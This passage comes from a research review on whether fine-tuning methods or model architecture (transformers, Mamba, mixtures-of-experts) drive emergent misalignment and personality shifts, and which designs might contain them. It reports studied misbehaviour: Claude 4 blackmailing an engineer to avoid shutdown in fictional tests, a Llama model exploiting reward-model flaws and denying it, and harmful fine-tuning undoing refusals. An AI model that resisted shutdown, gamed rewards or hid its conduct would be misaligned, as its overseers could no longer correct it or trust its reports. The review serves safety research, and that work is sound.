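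One proposed explanation is that a small LoRA can't easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a malicious persona that the model already has, whereas full fine-tuning has room to build the mechanism. In line with this, the LoRA's weight changes were concentrated along the persona direction at 3.7 times the chance level, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Misalignment also fell from 10.4 to 1.3 per cent as the LoRA's rank rose from 1 to 64. But the higher-rank versions also fitted the training data better, so rank alone may not be the cause.

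Mukherjee and colleagues found that the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning hardly matters. They compared how often a model showed a trait inside and outside the training domain, and found that the two rates approximately follow

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. The slope β describes how strongly the outside rate follows the inside rate. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe advice 90 per cent of the time inside the training domain gives it 70 per cent of the time outside. If weaker training lowers the inside rate to 50 per cent, the outside rate falls to 31 per cent.

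In Qwen2.5-14B, β differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the invented example, lowering β by that much would reduce the 70 per cent to 64. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, also changed β by at most 0.13. Such restrictions reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait. Training only the later layers, however, lowered the slope for unsafe advice.

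Both studies found little difference between the methods when models were trained on openly bad advice, the data Mukherjee and colleagues used for their unsafe models. The disagreement is limited to insecure code, which is not openly harmful, and to one 32-billion-parameter model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, insecure code caused little misalignment at any LoRA rank. The method of updating the weights can therefore matter a great deal for some data, but a rule such as "full fine-tuning is safer" would be too broad. Neither comparison measured factual accuracy.

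### Changing what the model reads about AI

If fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining, developers could try to improve those characters first. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and varied what the training text said about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic articles and stories, about 1 per cent of the text, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly.

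The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. One action was always bad but tempting, for example because it would let the AI avoid being shut down. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions the synthetic text was based on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
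| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model chose good behaviour only slightly more often than chance. Training on good stories had a large effect, even on questions that weren't used to write the stories. Much of the effect remained after post-training by imitation and preferences. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad stories also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so bad stories don't always make a model behave worse.

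This study did measure factual knowledge. Adding good stories throughout training lowered the MMLU score from 53 to 51 per cent, and adding them only near the end lowered it to 47. Scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, stayed at 10 or 11 per cent. Tice and colleagues consider the average loss of 2 to 4 points over seven tests minimal. The six-point drop on MMLU is not negligible, but they had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance.

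The good stories did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the model on narrowly unsafe data, so a better starting character is not necessarily more stable.

The benefit may not last through heavier training either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of a model similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers added 230,000 of the same synthetic documents between pretraining and post-training, a stage called *midtraining*. They then trained the model to reason, by imitation and by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers.

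On the two-choice questions, the model that had read about good AI still did best and the one that had read about bad AI did worst, though the gaps were smaller. In conversation, both usually did as well as or better than a model that had read neither set. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of reading about misalignment may simply make the subject more prominent to the model. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and on programming problems did not differ significantly, but hallucination and abstention were not tested separately.

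The post-training in this experiment deliberately left out safety training, so the experiment shows that the documents' effect can fade when later training doesn't reinforce it. Documents may have more effect when combined with alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models adopted different values.

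### Teaching reasons

Anthropic tested how to make alignment training carry over to new situations. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves.

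Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the test, each paired with an answer in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers to such dilemmas using a prompt that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and trained the model on those answers without the prompt. The rate fell to 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more data.

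In a quite different dataset, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on advice also behaved best on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour on such separate checks.

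The reasons may not be the only thing that reduced misbehaviour. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Without that step, misbehaviour remained at 19 per cent. Rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the other changes.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions, and the documents also differed. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models remembered the constitution correctly or invented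 parts of it, but they do not report the effect on general factual accuracy. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good traits directly. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). The improvement spread beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. Later harmful fine-tuning also eroded the traits less, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer* (2026). This is closer to a test of stability than the Claude experiments, which repaired bad behaviour but did not check whether fine-tuning could bring it back.

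It is still unclear how far such successes extend. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports training methods that reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. This is consistent with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where the obvious form of training generalised poorly but a less obvious one did much better.

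### Is the architecture therefore irrelevant?

These experiments show that a change of training alone can change the outcome. The same Qwen2.5-32B network became broadly misaligned or stayed almost unaffected depending on a line in the training prompt or how trainers updated its weights. But this doesn't rule out architecture as a contributing cause, because a different network might need no inoculation or might shift despite it.

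A training method that works in one network may not work equally well in another. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, inoculation prompting protected a 32-billion-parameter model better than a 7-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on insecure code with LoRA had widespread effects only in the largest of three Qwen2.5 models. Both comparisons concern size, which is only one aspect of a network's design.

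## Does the architecture make a difference?

Narrow fine-tuning has shifted the personality of ordinary transformers, mixtures-of-experts and at least one model without attention, so the shift doesn't depend on any one of these designs. Architecture may still affect how far a shift spreads, but the evidence is weak because models with different architectures nearly always have different pretraining data too.

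### Do errors pile up in word-by-word generation?

The best-known argument against the architecture concerns accuracy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that a model which writes one token after another cannot be reliable. Each token carries some risk of leading the answer astray, and the model can't go back and change what it has written. If the risk is e for every token and the risks are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

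(1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, only 13 per cent of 200-token answers are free of error. For 1,000-token answers, the figure is about one in 23,000. If this is right, better training can only delay the failure, and reliable long answers require a different design.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that is wrong about someone's identity will probably get the birthplace and career wrong too. Suppose that 10 per cent of 200-token answers contain 20 wrong tokens each and the rest contain none. The average error rate is still 1 per cent per token, but 90 per cent of the answers contain no errors. The formula also treats every error as final, although a model can write a false step in its reasoning and correct it a few lines later. The error rate per token, e, also depends on training. If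 training lowers it from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the same formula raises the share of flawless 200-token answers from 13 to 82 per cent.

Word-by-word generation can still make a bad start worse, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. That may be why training a model to open with a compliment seemed to make the rest of its replies slightly worse. But it can't explain a personality shift by itself, because the model also wrote word by word before fine-tuning. Nor can it explain factual errors by itself. OpenAI's lower limit on a base model's errors holds whether or not the model writes one word at a time, and a reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" favours guessing in any design.

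Diffusion language models would be a good test because they don't write from left to right. They start with masked text and fill in the gaps over several passes. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a small comparison in which both kinds of model had the same data, dimensions, optimiser and number of training steps. In a test on 1,000 generated samples, 93.4 per cent of the diffusion model's openings were unique, compared with 3.3 per cent for the left-to-right model, but the diffusion model's text was less fluent. The comparison covered training and text quality, not personality. Xie, Song and Luo note a lack of safety research on diffusion models in *Where to Start Alignment?*, and there seems to be no published test of whether narrow fine-tuning shifts these models' personality.

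### Does attention to the instructions fade?

In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues gave pairs of chatbots different system prompts and let them talk to each other. The models they tested, including Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attributed part of the drift to the attention mechanism.

At each step, attention divides a fixed total of 1 among all the tokens so far. If every token received an equal share, a 100-token system prompt would get 50 per cent of the attention when the text was 200 tokens long and 5 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens long. Real attention is far from equal, but the prompt does share the total with more tokens as the text grows.

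This is an effect of architecture on personality, but the weights don't change, so starting a new conversation undoes it. A fine-tuned model shows its new character in its first answer, when little other text competes with the system prompt. Many tests for emergent misalignment don't use a system prompt, so their results can't come from its influence fading.

Removing attention might not stop the instructions from fading either, because a state-space model's running memory has a fixed size and can lose them. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) found that Mamba, the best-known state-space model, loses some kinds of information more readily than others.

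### Five models near one line

Mukherjee and colleagues made the most direct comparison of architectures after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four transformers and the attention-free Falcon Mamba to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then measured how often the same trait appeared in other domains. They varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, so some models hardly picked up the trait and others learned it almost completely.

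For each pair of domains, the results lie near a straight line on the *probit* scale, the bell-curve scale they used to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning. It converts a rate of 84 per cent to about 1 and a rate of 16 per cent to about −1. It stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, where rates have little room to change, so a rise from 89 to 99 per cent is more than four times as large on this scale as a rise from 50 to 60.

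In all 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, a single line fitted to all five models explained about 90 per cent or more of the variation. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, it explained 97 per cent. The spread therefore depended mostly on how thoroughly a model had learned the trait, and much less on which model it was. Falcon Mamba, which has no attention, learned to give bad medical advice and became unsafe in other domains too, so attention is not necessary for the spread.

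The relationship between domains was also similar under the stricter criteria from the original insecure-code study, although the share of answers that counted as unsafe fell from 25.4 to 4.3 per cent.

A good fit to all five models can hide differences between them, so Mukherjee and colleagues also left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the other four. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line did no better than always guessing the left-out model's average. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 scores for unsafe advice were negative. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so an architecture could raise or lower the spread by several points without being noticeable in this test.

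The clearest outlier was a transformer, OLMo-3-7B. When the researchers trained it on reckless advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, while the other four models, including Falcon Mamba, had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. OLMo-3 isn't generally resistant, though, because its slope in the opposite direction, from medicine to extreme sports, was 0.82. Architecture can't explain the difference between these two results, since the network is the same in both.

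### Which layers change

Training only some of the layers made more difference than switching between these models usually did. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. The slope for unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

If α, the line's intercept, is −0.5 in both cases, a model that gives unsafe advice on 84 per cent of medical questions would give it on 55 per cent of questions about home repairs with a slope of 0.63, and on 45 per cent with a slope of 0.37. The shallower slope limits the spread only once the model has learned the trait well. If the model gave unsafe advice on only 16 per cent of medical questions, the figure for home repairs would be 13 per cent with the steeper slope and 19 per cent with the shallower one.

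The slope was lower for the last layers than for the first in 48 of 50 combinations of model and domains. Each model contributed ten combinations, so the pattern must have held in at least eight of Falcon Mamba's.

To check the effect without fitting lines, the researchers paired models changed in their first three layers with models changed in their last three that gave unsafe advice about equally often in the trained domain. They then compared the paired models in other domains.

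| Model | Comparisons | Median difference (last layers minus first) | Last layers safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 125 | −7.1 points | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70 | −2.3 points | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,112 | −1.6 points | 62% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80 | −1.3 points | 61% |
| Falcon Mamba-7B | 63 | −1.2 points | 59% |

Falcon Mamba benefited least from training the last layers, but only slightly less than OLMo-3. Training them helped in 59 per cent of Falcon Mamba's 63 overlapping comparisons, which is close to what chance would produce. Three blocks are also only 5 per cent of Falcon Mamba's depth, compared with 11 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The medians are small mainly because many of these models had barely learned the trait. Where both models in a pair gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the trained domain, training the last layers lowered the rate in other domains by a median of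 28 points and helped in 94 per cent of comparisons.

Whichever layers the researchers trained, models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the trained one. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The form of the training data may help explain this. In their printed examples, the user gives a name and says "I believe that" before making a mistaken claim. If the test questions follow the same pattern, they closely resemble the training data whatever their subject, and the distance account would predict that sycophancy would spread almost completely.

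Training the last layers can also limit the spread of useful skills. When the researchers taught Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, improvements from training the last layers carried over less well to other kinds of text and other languages. The method therefore seems to limit generalisation overall, not just the spread of bad character.

It is unclear why depth matters. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe answers worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no steady trend with depth. The layers where a trait is easiest to bring out therefore don't reliably predict where training will make it spread.

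### Where fine-tuning leaves its mark

Transformers and state-space models do differ in where fine-tuning changes them. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, measured two properties of each layer:

necessity = error without the layer − error with it

plasticity = size of the weight change during fine-tuning

They then ranked the layers by each property and correlated the rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that fine-tuning changes the most necessary layers most, and −1 would mean that it changes them least.

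In every transformer tested of up to 14 billion parameters, the correlation was negative. The network depended most on its early layers, while fine-tuning mainly changed the late ones. The correlation was positive in models from the original Mamba family, and it was +0.54 in RWKV, another design without standard attention. Full fine-tuning gave the same pattern as LoRA. In two larger transformers, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation was close to zero, so the contrast may not extend to leading models.

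This difference affected forgetting. Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned six layers of a model on one task, then on another, and measured how much worse the model had become at predicting text from the first task. In transformers, fine-tuning the most plastic layers caused significantly more forgetting than fine-tuning the least plastic ones. In the Mamba models, the choice of layers made no significant difference.

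Training only a transformer's late layers may therefore involve a trade-off. It limits the spread of unsafe advice, but repeated fine-tuning there is more likely to overwrite what the model learned in the previous round. The experiment did not test whether the model also loses facts from pretraining.

These results also weaken the comparison with Falcon Mamba, the only state-space model that Mukherjee and colleagues tested. Its correlation was −0.02, between those of the transformers and the other Mamba models, and its forgetting depended weakly on the choice of layers. It is thus one of the least typical state-space models. Its place near the transformers' line shows that a shift can spread without attention, but is weak evidence of how strongly other state-space models would shift.

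Abbes and colleagues compared two architectures on the same training data within a single network, Zamba2-2.7B, which has 9 attention blocks and 45 Mamba blocks. Fine-tuning changed the attention blocks disproportionately. They make up 17 per cent of the blocks but received 36 per cent of the weight change under LoRA and 32 per cent under full fine-tuning. However, they accounted for only 10 per cent of the necessity.

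Even so, most of the change in Zamba2 occurred in its Mamba blocks. This strengthens the suspicion that the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B looked so stable in Domingues and colleagues' comparison at least partly because their LoRA didn't modify its state-space parts.

### Do experts keep a shift contained?

A mixture-of-experts model might contain a shift better than a dense model. If the router sent medical questions to one group of experts and home-repair questions to another, training on bad medical advice would not change the home-repair experts. This would also fit the superposition account, because features in separate experts would interfere less.

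There is some evidence that architecture makes a difference. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* tested GPT-oss-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B after fine-tuning them on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser a model was, meaning the smaller the part of the network it used for each token, the less misaligned it became. Mixtral uses 2 of the 8 experts in each layer, while Qwen3 uses 8 of 128. But the three models come from three different developers, and Mixtral is well over a year older than the other two. Its pretraining data or safety training could explain the result just as well as its routing.

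Experts also don't divide the work by subject as neatly as the idea requires. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) reports that Mixtral's developers found its router responds more to syntax than to topic. Siddiky compared the routing of 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. Of Mixtral's 256 experts across 32 layers, 176 accounted for 80 per cent of the routing for the harmless prompts, and 174 did for the harmful ones. Most experts served both groups about equally.

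To see whether a few experts nevertheless control refusals, Siddiky switched off five that the model used more for harmless prompts. Mixtral then refused 14 of 100 harmful prompts, down from 24. Switching off five experts chosen by another measure reduced refusals from 34 to 22. These effects are small, and the unmodified model's refusals differed by 10 between the two tests. Safety behaviour in Mixtral seems to involve many experts, but the study is too small to establish how many.

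The router itself can change during fine-tuning. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how differently a model routes a harmful request before and after training:

routing drift = D(routing before ‖ routing after)

where D is again the KL divergence. If the router used to give one of two experts 90 per cent of the weight and now gives it 60 per cent, the drift is about 0.23.

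The team fine-tuned three mixture-of-experts models on 5,500 ordinary instructions, and separately on 5,000 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. Drift increased as training went on in both cases, and the models with more drift gave more harmful answers. The ordinary instructions had a smaller effect, but they did make the models less safe. The harmful mixture had a large one. When the ordinary part of the mixture consisted of summaries of conversations, the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers rose as follows:

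| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% |

Both drift and harm grow with the amount of training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Holding the routing in place reduced the harm, which is better evidence of a causal link.

Kim and colleagues also cite studies in which disabling particular experts made models much less safe. Those findings and Siddiky's can both be true, though they seem opposed, because an expert may contribute to nearly every answer and still be one that refusals depend on.

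Sparsity offered little protection against direct training on harmful answers. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned five larger mixture-of-experts models on 500 harmful examples alone, between 67 and 84 per cent of the models' answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 1 to 7 per cent before. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, reached 67 per cent. This shows that fine-tuning can undo safety training despite the routing, though the change is not a personality shift in the strict sense, because the test resembled the training data.

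The models differed much more in how much knowledge they lost than in how much safety they lost. On a version of MMLU, Qwen3's score fell by half a point, GPT-oss's by 8 points and Mixtral's by 12. All three are mixtures-of-experts, so that design alone is a poor predictor of how much knowledge a model will lose.

### Do different designs learn the same features?

If personas come from pretraining text, different architectures that learn from similar text should contain similar features. Studies of small models partly support this. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with transformers and found that most features were similar. The mechanism that continues a repeated pattern also had much the same structure in both. One difference was that Mamba stores information about a token only when it processes the next one.

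Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, give a more dramatic figure. They report that 99.98 per cent of the features in a small Mamba model align with a feature in Pythia-70M, a small transformer. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the highest overlap:

overlap = tokens that activate both features / tokens that activate at least one

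The researchers counted an overlap above 0.35 as alignment, but they chose that threshold after seeing that the values ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Even at 0.41, two features that each respond to 100 tokens share only about 58 tokens. Two unrelated features that each respond to a random half of all tokens would overlap by 0.33, and picking the best match for each feature from 32,768 candidates, as the researchers did, raises the overlap expected by chance. Without a measurement of that chance overlap, the 99.98 per cent is weak evidence of alignment.

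*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) used a proper baseline and found a weaker resemblance. It tested four transformers and one Mamba model on short texts, checking how often two models agreed on which other text was most similar to a given one. Pairs of transformers agreed 39 per cent of the time, and pairs that included Mamba agreed 23 per cent of the time. Agreement by chance would be 0.6 per cent. A second set of texts gave the same ordering.

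The Mamba model may be closer to the others than this suggests. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's, the pairs with Mamba were no longer the weakest, and the most accurate map was between Mamba and a transformer. Two networks can represent much the same information along different directions. A persona vector from a transformer might therefore have a counterpart in a state-space model, but copying the vector across unchanged would not work.

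However, similar features don't necessarily work in the same way. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu compared how transformers, state-space models and hybrids learn a task from examples in the prompt. The models could perform about equally well with different internal mechanisms. All of these studies concern general features of language, so it is still unknown whether state-space models have anything like the "toxic persona" feature.

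### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments changes the architecture alone and then measures personality. Mukherjee and colleagues measured personality, but their five models differ in pretraining data and post-training as well as architecture. The comparison inside Zamba2 holds the data fixed but measures changes in the weights, not personality. The diffusion experiment also holds the data fixed, but its two models had different training objectives. The warmth study reports testing a range of architectures, but its models may all be transformers.

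Researchers could make a better comparison with Mamba and Pythia, two model families pretrained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and released in several sizes. They could give a Mamba model and a Pythia model of the same size identical post-training, fine-tune each on the same good and bad answers, and compare how far a trait spreads beyond the trained domain when both models show it equally often within that domain.

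Researchers would need many runs to compare architectures, because results vary a great deal even when the architecture stays the same. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the training with different random seeds and found that only 2 of 12 open-weight models consistently became misaligned. Larger models were more susceptible in their experiments, although size did not explain the ranking in Domingues and colleagues' comparison. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the broad misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Two architectures that learn at different speeds could therefore look different only because the researchers stopped training both after the same number of steps.

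Model size is the main obstacle to testing whether architecture matters. The largest model in the original Mamba family has only about 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on the usual data may not shift the personality of such small models enough to reveal a difference. Fine-tuning on data with contrasting examples, which gave models of 4 and 8 billion parameters a 19th-century persona, might make the test more sensitive.

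## Which architectures might keep a personality stable, and at what cost to factuality?

Nobody has yet shown that an architecture keeps a chat model's personality stable through later fine-tuning. Several designs might help, because they put manner, facts or unwanted habits in separate parts of the network, so that training can change one part without changing the others. Developers have to build some of these designs in before pretraining. They can add others to a finished model, and these are closer to training methods because they leave the original network unchanged.

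### Can manner be separated at all?

All these designs assume that a model's manner is to some degree separate from its knowledge. Some evidence for this comes from attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer that pick out earlier tokens and pass on information from them. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for heads that produce six personas, including evil, sycophantic, hallucinating and humorous ones. They calculated a persona vector for each head and scored its contribution to the layer with a dot product:

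head score = head's persona vector · whole attention layer's persona vector

In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in a single layer scored highly for every persona. The researchers told Qwen to play each persona while they set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in that layer and then in two others. The personas faded quickly, but switching off random heads didn't have this effect. Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and its scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly changed.

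The MMLU result is weak evidence about factual accuracy. When Izawa and colleagues steered the models so strongly that their text became incoherent, MMLU scores dropped by no more than 0.5 per cent for every persona except the hallucinating one. A stable multiple-choice score therefore doesn't mean that a model's free-text answers are still accurate.

Harmful personas also seem harder than harmless ones to separate from a model's other abilities. Strengthening them through the selected heads sometimes hurt knowledge and instruction-following more than ordinary steering did. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful answers partly depend on the same circuits as factual reasoning. In two larger models, one of them a mixture-of-experts, the style heads were spread over several layers.

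Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training only the attention layers protects old facts supports the same conclusion. Training a model's manner in those layers alone might therefore leave most facts intact. This is conjecture, because nobody seems to have fine-tuned only the style heads on bad advice and measured how far the trait spread.

### Separate modules on a frozen base

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, gave each desired trait its own module. Their system, TrinityX, freezes Llama 2 7B and trains three small modules on separate data, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In each feed-forward layer, a router decides how much each module contributes:

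output = a × helpful module + b × harmless module + c × honest module

Training one module leaves the weights of the other two unchanged. But the outputs of all three are added together, so a corrupted module would still affect every answer in which the router weighted it heavily.

Kashyap and colleagues compared the separate modules with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same kind of router for both:

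| Fine-tuning | Answers preferred by the judge | Unsafe answers | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | 91% | 23% | 78% |
| Ordinary | 88% | 30% | 94% |

On these figures, the modules made the model safer but lowered its truthfulness by about 15 points. The paper's discussion swaps the two truthfulness figures, probably by mistake, since the same table shows similar gaps under two other router settings. The full system scored 98.7 per cent on half of TruthfulQA, but its honesty module had been trained on the other half. On HoneSet, a different test, the system scored 66.1 per cent.

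The truthfulness score also gives no advantage to a model that abstains instead of guessing. It multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, but one abstains on the rest and the other invents answers. If abstentions count as truthful but uninformative, the first model scores 100% × 80% = 80%, and the second scores 80% × 100% = 80%. Kashyap and colleagues did not fine-tune the finished system on new data, so its stability is untested.

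*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) runs two personas one after the other. The main model answers first, and then a LoRA adapter trained to act as an honest reviewer is switched on to judge the answer. With the adapter off, the model is exactly the original, so the reviewer can't make normal answers less accurate.

The researchers tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. The best reviewer flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a flaw and cleared 95.3 per cent of the others. An ordinary Llama reviewing the same answers caught 46.1 per cent of those that exploited a flaw. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting one.

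The reviewer was very poor at catching fabricated statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may flatter or cheat knowingly but invent a number without representing it as false. If so, this kind of reviewer is least useful for factual errors. It also reports only on the main persona, and further training could still change that persona.

Fine-tuning through an adapter makes a personality shift reversible, but Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA experiments with insecure code showed that it doesn't contain the shift while the adapter is on.

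### Holding the router in place

In a mixture-of-experts, developers can try to keep the router's choices stable. Kim and colleagues, who found that these choices drift during fine-tuning, built a defence called SafeMoE. They record how the original model routes 100 harmful requests, then interrupt the fine-tuning at intervals with steps that reduce

D(original routing ‖ current routing)

averaged over those requests and all layers. This adds about 2 per cent to the training time. On three smaller models trained to summarise conversations or write database queries, it cost at most about one point of performance on the task.

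The researchers also tried the penalty on the five larger models they had fine-tuned only on harmful examples. The knowledge scores come from 570 MMLU questions.

| Model | Unsafe answers: without → with penalty | Knowledge before training | Knowledge after, without penalty | Knowledge after, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% → 7% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67% → 4% | 89.6% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
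| Phi-3.5-MoE | 83% → 2% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% → 3% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 78% → 8% | 78.9% | 66.5% | 78.4% |

The penalty barely reduced the models' knowledge and spared Mixtral a loss of nearly 12 points. These are the best measured results for any design discussed here, but they concern refusals of harmful requests. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the penalty stops a model trained on bad medical advice from also giving bad advice about money, or whether the models still answered "I don't know".

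Keeping the router stable can also block improvements. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which full fine-tuning made OLMoE safer. When the researchers forced the safer model to use its routing from before fine-tuning, the share of harmless answers fell by 38 to 46 percentage points. Most of the improvement had come from sending harmful requests to different experts, so a penalty on routing changes might have prevented it. A method that repaired the experts lost only 4 to 6 points in the same test.

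Training may also bypass a safeguard placed at any single location. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a block on selected features at one layer stopped working with longer training, perhaps because earlier layers had learned to carry the trait through features the block didn't cover. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 random harmless examples could displace a model's refusals. LoRA limited the damage only when there was little data. That study recommends distributing safety more deeply through the network, which is harder to do after pretraining.

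### Sending updates to chosen parts

Gradient routing controls where a network stores what it learns. In the method of Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, the trainers choose a mask for each kind of example:

change in a part = −learning rate × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 lets a training example change a part of the network, and a mask of 0 prevents it. All parts still help produce the output. If the trainers let every example of one kind change only the same region, they can later delete that region and much of what the model learned from those examples.

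The method can work even when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and sent labelled stories about forests to extra neurons. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting the extra neurons reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. The likely reason, which they call *absorption*, is that once the extra neurons can predict forest stories, an unlabelled one produces little error, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

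The more data the researchers routed, the worse the small model became at other stories. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "vaccine", to a fixed set of neurons. Deleting these neurons at first raised the error on ordinary web text even more than on dangerous biology text. A short retraining repaired most of the general damage, but the loss of biology knowledge was more lasting.

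*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) improved the masks so that they disturbed the rest of the model less, and found that unlabelled examples mainly changed the designated parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built the separation into the architecture before pretraining. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. A text about virology passes through the core and the virology module. Training on it always changes the module but only sometimes changes the core.

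Roland and colleagues measure lost performance as a share of training. A score of 0.94 means a model predicts text as well as an ordinary one that has completed 94 per cent of its training. In a small model with four modules, the core scored 0.94 on general stories, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained without the restricted stories. In experiments with up to 20 modules, the score was about 0.88. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method's results stayed close to those of separately trained models, and the separation became clearer with size.

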